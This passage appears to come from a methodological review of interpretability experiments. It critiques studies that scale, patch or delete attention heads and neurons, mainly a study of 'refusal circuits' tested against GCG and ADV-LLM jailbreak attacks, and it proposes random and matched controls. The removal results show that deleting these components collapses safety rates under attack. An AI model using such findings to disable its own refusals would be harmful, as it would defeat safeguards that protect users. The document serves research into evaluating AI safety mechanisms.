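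A researcher who tries several factors and reports the best one will tend to overstate the effect, because the best result is partly the luckiest. Suppose none of $k$ factors has any real effect, and the measured gain at each has a standard error of σ. If the gains are roughly normal and every pair has correlation ρ, the largest gain will average

$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ independent standard normal numbers. It is 1.16 for five factors and 1.87 for twenty. The gains are correlated because the researcher compares every factor with the same unedited model.

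If an edit changed the outcome on about 174 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be one percentage point. If the errors for five useless scale factors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the five would then appear to add about 0.8 points, which is as large as the gain Su and colleagues report for Llama. They don't describe using separate questions to choose the factor, so their figures may include some of this bias.

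The refusal study mostly avoids this problem for its heads, because Chu and colleagues used the same head share (3%) and scale factor (2) in every model. At this setting, the average safety rate under GCG is 74%. If they had picked the best of the 27 combinations of head share and factor for each model, the average would have been about 86%. Some of that difference reflects real variation between models, since Guanaco's rate would have risen from 28% to 71%, but some would be luck, and a single sweep can't separate the two.

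The usual remedy is to choose the factor on one set of prompts and report the effect on another. Yu and colleagues came close, since their 200 tuning prompts made up only 0.3% of the final test. However, the tuning and test prompts drew on the same countries and capitals, so the result shows that the factor works for new pairings but not whether it works for new facts. Another remedy is to fix the factor in advance, as Su and colleagues did when they used −1 to suppress "French", "San Francisco" and two other concepts. It's best to publish the whole curve as well, including the factors at which the model breaks.

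If a researcher searches for the scale factor that works best for a circuit and then applies that same factor to other components, the comparison favours the circuit.

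## Whether other components would have done as well

Doubling a circuit's weights may make a model refuse more often, but doubling the weights of some other heads and neurons might do the same. One can check by repeating the edit elsewhere in the model and comparing the effects. The answer can depend entirely on the kind of edit, as it did when two researchers edited the same heads in two ways.

### Two edits to the same heads

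Wang and Veitch studied Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They first repeated a published steering method. For each head, they trained a small classifier to tell from the head's output whether a text contained a truthful or an untruthful answer, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They then subtracted each head's average output on untruthful answers from its average on truthful ones, and added the resulting vector to the head's output while the model wrote its own answers.

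For comparison, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads and steered them in the same way at a range of strengths. Language models scored the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid every falsehood by saying nothing useful. On the product of the two scores, the selected heads scored significantly higher than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

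Wang and Veitch then kept the same heads and changed the edit. Instead of computing the vectors from averages, they trained them to make truthful answers more probable relative to untruthful ones. The edited layer computes

$$r' = r + \sum_h W^O_h z_h + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in S} W^O_h b_h$$

where $o$ lists the outputs $z_h$ of all the heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of heads under test, and training chooses $a$ and the vectors $b_h$. The edit can write to the residual stream only through the output projections of the heads in $S$.

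With trained vectors, editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as editing every head. But editing the random sets of heads often worked just as well, even though most of those sets had no effect under steering. Wang and Veitch also sampled 24 single heads at random. At five of them, a trained edit was as effective as one across every head, and none of the five had a highly accurate classifier.

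They trace the problem to using the same statistics for the selection and the first edit. A classifier is accurate when a head's average outputs on truthful and untruthful answers are far apart relative to the noise, and the steering vector is the difference between those averages. Suppose one head's output is a single number that averages 3 on truthful answers and 1 on untruthful ones, while another head averages 1.1 and 1.0, all with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error of each difference is 0.14. The first head's difference of 2 is a reliable estimate, but the second head's difference of 0.1 is smaller than its standard error, so steering along it may push the wrong way. The random heads could therefore fail because the method produced poor steering vectors for them, so their failure is weak evidence about whether they can influence truthfulness.

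Trained edits at the selected heads still did slightly better than those at random heads in one case, when the model had to assign probabilities to fixed multiple-choice answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence either.

The single-head result also involves more than one head. Each edit writes to only one head, but it can read from all 32 heads in the layer because the vector $a$ covers all their outputs. The edit therefore has 4,096 trained numbers for reading and 128 for writing. The result shows that a researcher can introduce truthful behaviour through many different heads, but it doesn't show that each of those heads already carries the relevant information.

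### Where facts are and where edits work

An earlier study had found a similar gap between locating a fact in a model and changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to the representation of "Paris" so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers from the run without noise and measured how much of the probability of "France" returned. Layers that restore more of this probability seem to carry more of the fact.

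Next, they used ROME, which rewrites one MLP down-projection, to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. If tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, edits should work best at that layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

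These particular numbers are less striking because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried edits that more closely resembled tracing, including one that amplified a fact the model had already learned. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

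They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Tracing where information travels in the unedited model answers a different question from editing, which shows where a change would be effective. They also point out that many studies confirm a proposed location by editing it and seeing the expected change, which leaves open whether editing another location would have had the same effect.

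### Does scaling leave less to chance?

The finding that trained edits work almost anywhere doesn't carry over directly to weight scaling. ROME computes the vector it writes, and Wang and Veitch trained theirs, so both edits can use whichever direction produces the desired behaviour. Scaling adjusts a single number and can only strengthen what a component already writes. If a head writes nothing relevant to refusal, doubling it shouldn't cause refusals, except through side effects such as normalisation. Scaling is therefore less likely to succeed by chance.

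A restricted edit doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The first edit to the truthfulness heads was restricted too, and the selected heads easily outperformed the others because the selection favoured heads on which that edit would work. The selection criterion and the edit are even more closely related in the refusal study. Chu and colleagues chose refusal heads and neurons by how far they write along the refusal direction, and scaling multiplies exactly that quantity.

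If the scores of LLaMA-3's 1,024 heads on this measure were normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top 31 would average about 2.3, and doubling them would push the stream about 70 units towards refusal. Doubling 31 random heads would push it by zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. Selection alone would therefore put the refusal heads more than 12 standard deviations ahead of the random average. The "one free number" doesn't count the choice of components, and there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 31 heads from 1,024.

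Chu and colleagues test each group of components, several combinations and dozens of scaling settings, but they never scale a random set of components for comparison. They did remove random components in a separate ablation experiment, but there they measured how strongly the refusal heads write towards refusal, not whether the answers were safe. They nevertheless say that the response to scaling "validates our identification" of the components as "critical leverage points for model alignment". "Leverage points" is a fair description, since the edit does change behaviour, but without the comparison we don't know how many other sets of components would change it as much.

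Random scaling would also be worth trying because it could show whether GCG attacks fail when the model changes in almost any way. GCG optimises a string of tokens against a particular model, so the string may not work on an altered one. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters the prompt, reached nearly the same safety rate as the circuit edit, so these strings do seem fragile. If doubling 31 random heads also broke many of the attacks, part of the gain in the main results would have nothing to do with refusal. Fragile strings can't explain the gains under regenerated GCG, because Chu and colleagues optimised those strings against the edited models, but those gains were smaller. Very large scale factors made the models less safe, so disturbing a model doesn't always help, though a milder disturbance might have a different effect.

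A random control would be most informative for the detection heads. Chu and colleagues selected these heads by the words they attend to rather than by their output, yet doubling them made LLaMA-2 far safer under ADV-LLM. If doubling random heads from the same layers had little effect, that would be good evidence that heads attending to harmful words contribute to refusal.

### A thousand random draws

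Ablation studies offer better examples of such controls. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words, then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to select the five heads whose removal hurt performance most and another 100 to measure the effect of removing them.

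Comparing components requires edits that change the intended component. While auditing existing code, Huang found an ablation that zeroed one head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. By that point, the output projection has already mixed the heads. If two heads write (1, 2) and (3, −1), the layer's output is (4, 1), and removing the first head should leave (3, −1). Zeroing the first half of the output instead leaves (0, 1), which doesn't match the result of removing either head or both. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the mistaken and correct ablations had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap.

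A weight edit can also change the wrong heads. In the notation used here, a head's block of the output projection is a group of columns. If a researcher scales the corresponding group of rows instead, the code runs without an error, but the edit rescales a slice of every head's output. This mistake is easy to make because some software stores the matrix transposed.

The choice of measure can hide differences between a circuit and its controls. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right but none of the simple addition problems in a second task. Its accuracy on addition couldn't fall any further, and its accuracy on copying could stay the same even if the model became much less confident in the right answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer. The refusal study has the same problem with plain harmful requests. Most of its models had almost no room to improve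 on them, so a circuit and a random set could both score 100% and appear equally good.

Removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. Huang compared this average with 1,000 draws of five heads from the whole model, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 draws of other heads from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 draws reached 0.412. If $k$ of $B$ random draws do at least as well as the selected components, the p-value is

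$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

so each comparison gives p = 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws can produce. The draws from the same layers matter because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where removing any head might have been unusually harmful.

Huang selected the heads by the effect of removing them, so we would expect them to have larger effects than other heads on the same test. The fresh examples show that the ranking wasn't due to chance, and the controls show how much larger the effects are than those of typical heads. The controls would have provided stronger support if Huang had picked the heads for another reason, such as their attention patterns, and had predicted a large effect.

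The evidence that the heads matter specifically for copying was weaker. Removing them also reduced the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27 nats, a difference of 0.139 nats between the tasks. About 8% of random draws showed at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. Removing the heads still affected copying more than either set of controls did, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001), so the test can detect a large difference.

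Huang arranges causal claims on a ladder. The lowest rung is correlation. The second is decodability, which means that a classifier can read the information from the component. The third is an intervention effect, the fourth is a causal contribution specific to the task, and the top rung is a mechanistic role, an account of what the component computes. Huang places the GPT-2 heads on the third rung because they beat matched controls on new examples but weren't reliably specific to the task. The scaling results in the refusal study also show an intervention effect, but there were no controls to compare it with.

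### Controls that contain the circuit

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models give up a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B." They replaced each attention head's output with its output from the prompt without the hint, then ranked the heads by how often this restored the correct answer. In three models, patching the top eight heads together restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of new cases, while patching random sets of eight restored it in at most 8%.

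A later experiment in the same study failed its comparison with a control. Hints affect Tulu-3-8B more after its final stage of training than before it, and Gupta and colleagues wanted to know which layers were responsible. When they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions, each version moved most of the way towards the other's sensitivity to hints. They had decided in advance that this swap should have more than twice the effect of the strongest control, but swapping some random sets of layers moved the model 63% to 74% of the way.

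Those random sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the most important of the heads that pass on the hinted answer. Gupta and colleagues then ran new controls that left out the layers with known circuit heads, and each of these random sets moved the model less than 30% of the way. Leaving out those layers makes sense, since a random set that contains part of the circuit doesn't test an alternative to it. But they changed the rule after seeing the first result and tested it on the same questions, and excluding effective layers is bound to make the controls weaker. It seems safest to report both results, which together show that the swap works in some places besides the six middle layers, but not in most.

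Gupta and colleagues met another difficulty when they multiplied the model's attention to the hint. They chose the multiplier so that certain heads in one version would attend to the hinted letter as much as they do in the other. This worked in the middle layers, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. In the control layers, the edit closed at most 43% of the gap in attention, so its weak effect on behaviour proved little, and they decided that the comparison wasn't fair. Scaling a circuit can run into the same problem. If the control heads have small outputs, doubling those outputs is a much smaller intervention than doubling the circuit's.

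Claims about the path of a signal also need random controls. In Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues proposed that three early heads read the hint and three later heads pass it on. Patching the early heads reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only 1 when they held the later heads fixed. Patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10, but only 3 with the later heads fixed. The later heads pass on the influence of many heads, so the path isn't specific to the three early ones.

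### Training only the selected components

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) combined scaling with training. They first compared correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems to find the word at which a solution goes wrong. They then searched for a small set of components whose doubled output makes the model prefer the right word at that point. Finally, they used gradient training to change only this circuit's weights.

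The largest gain from this method was in Gemma-2-2B, where training 1.59% of the components raised accuracy from 41.1% to 52.5%. Prakash and colleagues also ran the same training without restricting it to the selected components. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for their better way of finding the decisive word.

| Model | Share of components selected | Gain, selected components only | Gain, all components |
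|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 |

The differences between the last two columns are about as large as the variation between training runs, so a very small set of components is enough for nearly all of the gain. But the comparison doesn't show that these particular components are needed, because it doesn't include training an equally small random set. That control is important because, in the truthfulness results, training at random heads often worked as well as training at selected ones.

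With this version of the method, there is little evidence that training only the selected components does less damage elsewhere, which would still be a reason to prefer them. On four measures of general knowledge and truthfulness, the worst loss in any model was 0.6 points whether or not training was restricted to those components. With the cruder way of finding the decisive word, however, unrestricted training lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on one trivia benchmark by 4 points, compared with 0.4 points for the selected components.

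### A matched control for a scaled circuit

A researcher could test whether doubling 31 other heads in LLaMA-3 works as well as doubling the 31 refusal heads. If the refusal heads still do better, there are fewer possible explanations the more closely the other heads resemble them.

| Property matched | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Number of components | Changing this many components makes attacks fail, whichever ones they are |
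| Component type | Strengthening attention relative to the MLPs makes the model more cautious |
| Layer | Edits at these depths have large effects, for example because many layers follow |
| Size of write | A disturbance this large breaks the attack or drowns out the request |
| Alignment with the refusal direction | A push of this strength towards refusal works whatever its source |

The first three are easy to match. For each refusal head, the researcher draws a replacement from the other heads in its layer. LLaMA-3 has 32 heads per layer, so there are plenty to choose from unless the circuit takes up most of a layer. The same procedure works for the 14,336 neurons in each layer. Given the experience of Gupta and colleagues, it's best to exclude the detection heads from the pool in one set of draws and allow them in another.

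To match the size of the heads' writes, the researcher should measure the average length of the vector each head adds to the stream on the test prompts. The size of the output projection isn't a substitute, because the value weights can offset it. Matching heads one by one isn't enough either, because the circuit heads' vectors may point in similar directions and so have a longer sum. Ignoring for simplicity that the heads are in different layers, 31 control vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have a sum of length 5.6. If every pair of circuit vectors has a cosine of 0.2, which is plausible for heads selected for pointing the same way, their sum has length 14.7. The control heads would then have to be scaled by about 3.6 to change the stream as much as doubling the circuit does. A careful study would report results for the controls at factors of both 2 and 3.6.

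The last match is the hardest to make because Chu and colleagues took the heads with the highest scores for writing towards refusal, so no other head scores as high. Suppose two refusal heads in one layer each write a vector of length 2, of which 0.4 lies along the refusal direction. Two control heads in the same layer write vectors of the same length, but with only 0.1 along that direction. Doubling the refusal heads pushes the stream 0.8 towards refusal, while doubling the control heads pushes it 0.2. To match the refusal heads' push, the control heads would have to be scaled by 5, which would change the stream about four times as much as doubling the refusal heads does.

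The researcher can get around this by doubling the control heads and making up the difference in push by steering. In the example, adding a fixed vector of length 0.6 along the refusal direction brings the total push to 0.8 for both edits. If the heads' writes are otherwise at right angles, the total change to the stream has a length of 2.88 for the circuit and 2.94 for the control. The two edits now match on every property in the table, at least on average, but the push varies differently from prompt to prompt because the added vector is fixed.

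Detection heads need a different matched control for the last row, because Chu and colleagues selected them by which words they attend to. For a head that gives 12% of its attention to "bomb" and 3% to "model", the control could be a head in the same layer that gives 12% to each. If doubling the control heads raises the safety rate as much as doubling the detection heads, the benefit comes from carrying more of the request forward, and the detection heads' stronger attention to harmful words adds nothing.

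The researcher should fix the scale factor beforehand or tune it for each control set with as many attempts as for the circuit. Huang could build thousands of controls without extra runs by averaging the effects of removing single heads. When the edit scales many heads together, their effects may not add up, so each control set needs its own run. With 19 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With 99 sets it is 0.01, but a test with 100 attack prompts then requires 9,900 responses per model. Recording the log-odds that the model begins with a refusal takes less compute, since it needs only one pass per prompt, and it avoids the limits of a refusal rate, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. The same runs should include harmless borderline requests and ordinary text, so that a control which merely damages the model doesn't count as a success.

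Matching the control to the circuit one property at a time shows where the circuit's advantage disappears. If random heads from any layer do as well, the selection contributed nothing to the result. If the advantage disappears only when the control receives the extra push towards refusal, the selection did find heads that write in an effective direction, but scaling can't distinguish them from any other source of the same push. The heads could still matter, because writing towards refusal may be how they contribute when the model runs normally. Testing this requires removing that contribution.

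## What ablation, patching and internal measurements add

To test their refusal circuit further, Chu and colleagues replaced the detection heads' output and measured the effect on the refusal heads. They also deleted parts of the circuit and counted how many responses were still safe.

### Patching the detection heads

The patching experiment used pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differed in a word such as "bomb" or "model". While a model processed the harmful prompt, Chu and colleagues replaced the detection heads' output with their output from the harmless prompt. They then measured how far the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. They also patched from the harmful prompt into the harmless one.

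Let $R(d, e)$ be the refusal heads' output when the detection heads' output comes from prompt $d$ and the model is otherwise processing prompt $e$, where each prompt is either harmful ($h$) or neutral ($n$). The results are shares of the normal gap between the two prompts:

$$\text{forward} = \frac{R(h,h)-R(n,h)}{R(h,h)-R(n,n)}, \qquad \text{backward} = \frac{R(h,n)-R(n,n)}{R(h,h)-R(n,n)}$$

For example, if the refusal heads write 1.0 on the harmful prompt and 0.2 on the harmless one, the gap is 0.8. If patching lowers the 1.0 to 0.76, the forward share is 30%. The table lists the measured shares alongside the percentage-point gains in safety rate from doubling the same detection heads.

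| Model | Forward share (%) | Backward share (%) | Gain under GCG | Gain under ADV-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 0.7 | 18.2 | 25 | 23 |
| LLaMA-2 | 30.3 | 65.5 | 13 | 69 |
| Mistral | 34.6 | 70.6 | 39 | 17 |
| Guanaco | 31.1 | 39.4 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3 | 51.5 | 25 | 1 |
| Qwen3 | 19.5 | 59.8 | 38 | 42 |

In five models, the forward share is between 19.5% and 34.6%. This shows that the detection heads influence the refusal heads and that the two groups aren't merely responding to the same earlier cause, which scaling alone couldn't establish. However, the experiment has no comparison with random heads, and Gupta and colleagues found that random early heads also had some influence on the later heads in their circuit.

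The backward share is larger than the forward share in every model. If the effects of the detection heads and the rest of the model added up, the two shares would be equal. They probably differ because other components carry some of the same information. Suppose harmful wording makes the detection heads supply 0.6 and other components supply 0.7, but the refusal heads' output can't exceed 1. Removing the detection heads' part lowers the output from 1 to 0.7, a forward share of 30%. Supplying only that part raises the output from 0 to 0.6, a backward share of 60%. LLaMA-2's shares are close to these.

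LLaMA-3 is the exception, with a forward share of almost zero. Chu and colleagues suggest that its route from detection to refusal is more diffuse, or that part of it bypasses these heads. They also note that the normal gap is much smaller in LLaMA-3 than in the other models, so shares based on that gap may be less reliable.

### When patching and scaling disagree

Doubling the detection heads improves LLaMA-3 by 25 points under GCG, although its forward share is only 0.7%. Guanaco has a share of 31.1% but gains only 2 points, which may be noise because the standard deviation across repeated runs of the unedited model is 2.7 points. If doubling worked mainly by driving the refusal heads, we might instead expect the largest gains in the models where patching has the largest effect.

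Across the six models, the gains under GCG have a correlation of −0.16 with the forward shares and 0.35 with the backward shares. With gains measured in log-odds, the correlation with the forward shares is −0.73. With only six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to reach the conventional threshold for significance, so these figures can't establish a relationship. They also don't support the expected one.

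The mismatch has several possible explanations, so it doesn't refute the proposed path. Doubling the detection heads may make LLaMA-3 safer without involving the refusal heads, for instance through neurons that affect the output directly. Or the refusal heads may already respond as strongly as they can to a plain harmful request, so that removing one of several signals makes no difference. If an attack weakened the other signals, the detection heads could matter much more. The patching experiment used plain requests and the scaling experiment used attacked ones, so they tested the circuit under different conditions.

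The two edits also change different parts of a head's output. For a head with write $w(x)$ on prompt $x$, patching from prompt $x'$ and scaling by α add these vectors to the stream:

$$\text{patching: } w(x') - w(x), \qquad \text{scaling: } (\alpha - 1)\,w(x)$$

Patching changes only the part of a head's output that differs between the two prompts, while scaling changes all of it. Suppose a head writes 5.0 along some direction when the prompt contains "bomb" and 4.8 when it contains "model". Patching changes this output by 0.2, and doubling changes it by 5.0. Most of what doubling adds is common to both prompts, so a large gain from scaling might not come from detecting harmful wording.

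A researcher could separate some of these explanations by doubling the detection heads on attacked prompts while holding the refusal heads' outputs at their values in the unedited model. If LLaMA-3's safety rate fell from 97% back to about 72%, the gain would depend on the refusal heads. If it stayed near 97%, the gain would come through another path in the model. Unlike the existing patching experiment, this test would use the same prompts and scale factor as the result it is meant to explain.

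### Removing the circuit

When Chu and colleagues deleted detection heads or safety neurons, the refusal heads' output fell much further than when they deleted the same number of random components. They also deleted the highest-scoring components of the whole circuit and measured the percentage of safe responses under the GCG attack.

| Share of components removed | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
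|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 54 | 51 | 3 | 29 | 55 |
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| 3% | 2 | 32 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 5% | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

These results considerably strengthen the case for the circuit. Doubling the heads raised the safety rate under GCG in all six models, and removing components lowered it in the five where it could fall further. If the circuit were only a convenient place to push a model towards refusal, we would have no particular reason to expect the model to become less safe without it.

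The necessity test is still incomplete. The safety rates have no random baseline, because the random deletions were part of the experiment on the refusal heads' output. The rates also come without measurements of general ability, such as MMLU scores or perplexity. Scaling 3% of the heads by 4 also reduced the safety rates to between 2% and 8%, so a very low rate can result from far too much of a component's output as well as from none, and in either case the model may be broken.

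Chu and colleagues conclude that the components are "not redundant". Deleting them together shows at most that the group is necessary, and the model could still work without any one of them. They also tested only attacked requests, on which most of the unedited models already did badly. Five of the models give safe responses to at least 99% of plain requests, so repeating those requests with the circuit deleted would better test whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

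### Backup heads and opposing heads

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its removal. This effect is called self-repair.

The best-known example is the circuit of 26 attention heads to which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed GPT-2 small's ability to complete the sentence about John giving Mary a drink. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) summarise what the heads do in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. Early heads detect that "John" appears twice. Subject-inhibition heads use this to make later heads attend less to "John". Name movers then copy "Mary" to the output, while negative name movers make the copied name less likely. Backup name movers normally do little, but take over when the main name movers fail.

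Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured each group's direct contribution to Mary's lead over John in the model's scores. The name movers add 3.576, the negative name movers subtract 2.094, and the backups add 0.427. With everything else included, the average lead is 2.942.

Removing the name movers directly subtracts their 3.576 from the lead, but the other heads' contributions may change in response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the backups' contribution rises to 2 and the negative name movers' shrinks to −1 because there is less for them to counteract. These changes restore 2.667, so the lead falls by only 0.909. A researcher who measured only the total effect would conclude that the name movers contribute about a quarter of what they do in normal operation.

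In general, let $D$ be the component's direct contribution at normal strength and $\Delta_j(\alpha)$ the change in the contribution of another component $j$. The change in the score is then

$$F(\alpha) - F(1) = (\alpha-1)D + \sum_j \Delta_j(\alpha)$$

Self-repair means that the sum has the opposite sign to the direct term. The rescaling before each layer can contribute to it as well.

Removing components in groups is one way around the problem. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained small add-on weights that concentrate a behaviour into fewer connections between components, which makes the resulting circuits easier to test exhaustively. On the task with John and Mary, cutting all of a circuit's connections lowered median accuracy from 99% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Cutting the same number of random connections left it at 98%. But when Senthil Kumar cut the connections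 one at a time, only a median 2.5% to 15% of a circuit's connections, depending on the task, lowered accuracy by 5 points or more.

Senthil Kumar also cut connections in pairs, and every circuit tested this way contained pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. Not all of these pairs are backups for each other. If one connection feeds another, cutting either may do all the damage, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum. If the two are backups, the joint effect is larger than the sum, because either can compensate for the loss of the other.

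A proposed circuit can also omit backups. The condensed circuit for this task lacks three of the eight known backup name movers, probably because the ranking method scores connections in an intact model, where backups have little effect. A researcher who scaled only the components in such a circuit would leave some of the model's backups untested.

Self-repair might also hide a component's importance under amplification. GPT-2's strongest negative name mover is in layer 10, one layer after the two strongest name movers, so their output can affect it. If doubling the name movers also doubled the negative name movers, Mary's lead would rise by 3.576 − 2.094 = 1.482, which is 41% of the direct effect. Backups that respond only to a missing signal would interfere with ablation but not with doubling. A component could therefore look unimportant in one test and important in the other, depending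 on which kind of compensation the model has.

A researcher can measure compensation by recording the direct contributions of all the other components at each scale factor. For the scaled refusal circuits, Chu and colleagues report what the models wrote but not how the unscaled components' contributions changed. Compensation could account for some of Guanaco's tiny gain from doubling the detection heads, but its responses alone can't show that.

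Compensation may also be only partial. Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied a second circuit in GPT-2, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. After they deleted other attention heads, patching one of the remaining heads had a larger effect, which they interpret as a sign that this head was compensating for the deleted ones. Accuracy still fell from 94% to 66% when they removed the 30% of heads with the smallest query weights.

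### Intact heads that copy the wrong name

In the pruning study, Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed heads or neurons from GPT-2 small without retraining, then tested the model on 300 sentences of the John and Mary type. Their main result was that removing 30% of the neurons cut accuracy from 94.8% to 17.7%, even though all 26 heads of the circuit stayed in place with their weights unchanged. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong name.

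The name movers' contribution to Mary's lead fell from 3.576 to −1.102. They still copied a name, but usually John. One gave 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary". Removing half of the model's attention heads, including the name movers, did less harm on this task, leaving accuracy at 45.7%, close to guessing.

The negative name movers also changed sign, from −2.094 to about 0.48, and now slightly favoured Mary. Faumi and Sumanathilaka count this as part of the malfunction. The change would also fit heads that still work normally, opposing whichever name the name movers copy, which in the pruned model is John.

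They attribute the failure to the loss of neurons that tell the heads where each name is. This is plausible, but their explanation depends on pruning having removed the neurons with the largest input weights, and they describe their method as removing those with the smallest. Removing 30% of the neurons at random also made the model prefer the wrong name (35.6% accuracy), so the effect doesn't depend entirely on which neurons are removed.

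The edit was also drastic, raising perplexity from 11.5 to 74.6, whereas the largest increase in the refusal study was from 11.6 to 18.4. The result shows that the effect of scaling a component depends on the state of the rest of the model, but it doesn't imply that modest scaling would turn a circuit against its usual function. Doubling the name movers increases Mary's lead in the intact GPT-2, while doubling the same heads with the same weights would increase John's lead in the pruned one.

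This might be relevant to the unexplained reversal in LLaMA-3, whose safety rate under ADV-LLM collapsed when the edit covered the neurons as well as the heads. Scaling the neurons changes the stream that the heads read, so the heads may attend to different words or contribute less to refusal. A researcher could check this by comparing the heads' attention and output on the same attacked prompts with and without the neuron edit.

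In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split the weight matrices of one of GPT-2's subject-inhibition heads into simpler parts, then removed one part from the query weights and one from the key weights. The head's usual attention pattern on this task largely disappeared. This confirms that these weights produce the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers changed. Scaling experiments that record only the answers miss any change in the attention pattern, so measuring both would be more informative.

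### Scaling one component to replace another

Researchers sometimes scale a component to make up for one they have removed. Gao and colleagues did this while simplifying a circuit that decides whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit came from one of their weight-sparse models, which they train with nearly all weights set to zero. In a few places, they deleted components that seemed redundant and rescaled others.

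If two neurons each write the same vector $v$, deleting one and doubling the other gives a smaller circuit with the same total output, $2v$. But the remaining neuron normally contributes only half of that output. Similarly, when scaling a component produces more of a behaviour, the component may be doing something it usually shares with other components.

The replacement may also work only on the task being studied. Suppose both neurons respond to open brackets, and the deleted one also responds to quotation marks. Doubling the remaining neuron is then a perfect substitute on lists of numbers but not on lists of strings. Gao and colleagues warn that merging components this way can hide cases where a model uses one component for several purposes, though they think the redundancy in this circuit was harmless.

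In the same circuit, amplifying a component that is really involved can make the model perform worse. One head averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, and the size of the average represents how deeply the list is nested. If that value exceeds a threshold, a later head makes the model produce two closing brackets. Doubling the first head's output would make an ordinary list look nested, so the model would make more mistakes. A researcher who expected amplification to improve the behaviour might wrongly conclude that the head had nothing to do with it.

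Knowing how the circuit works allows a more specific prediction. In a simplified version, the average is the number of open brackets divided by the number of tokens. A nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 at 10 tokens and 0.1 at 20 tokens. A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens also has an average of 0.1, so the model can't tell it from the longer nested list. Lengthening a nested list should therefore cause errors, much as halving the head's output would.

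Gao and colleagues tested the prediction about length and found that the full model, like the extracted circuit, often failed to close longer nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability did too. This is stronger evidence than a rise in the target behaviour would have been, because the explanation predicted a specific failure on ordinary inputs. One could also test the explanation by checking whether scaling the head's weights by 0.5 causes the same errors as doubling the length.

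### A test that every candidate passes

If several explanations predict that an intervention will succeed, its success doesn't help to choose between them. Senthil Kumar used patching to compare a condensed circuit for the John and Mary task with a circuit that standard methods had found in the original GPT-2, and with the whole unmodified model. The patches tested the published account of the 26 heads. If the name movers carry the answer, replacing their outputs with those from another prompt should change the answer to the name from that prompt. A similar test patches the signal from the subject-inhibition heads. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer changed as predicted.

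| Patched components | Condensed circuit | Standard circuit | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 99.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Subject-inhibition heads | 93.0 | 73.5 | 64.5 |

The patch to the name movers works almost every time in all three. The name movers write the answer directly to the output, so any circuit that includes them will pass the test, which could only reject a circuit that left them out.

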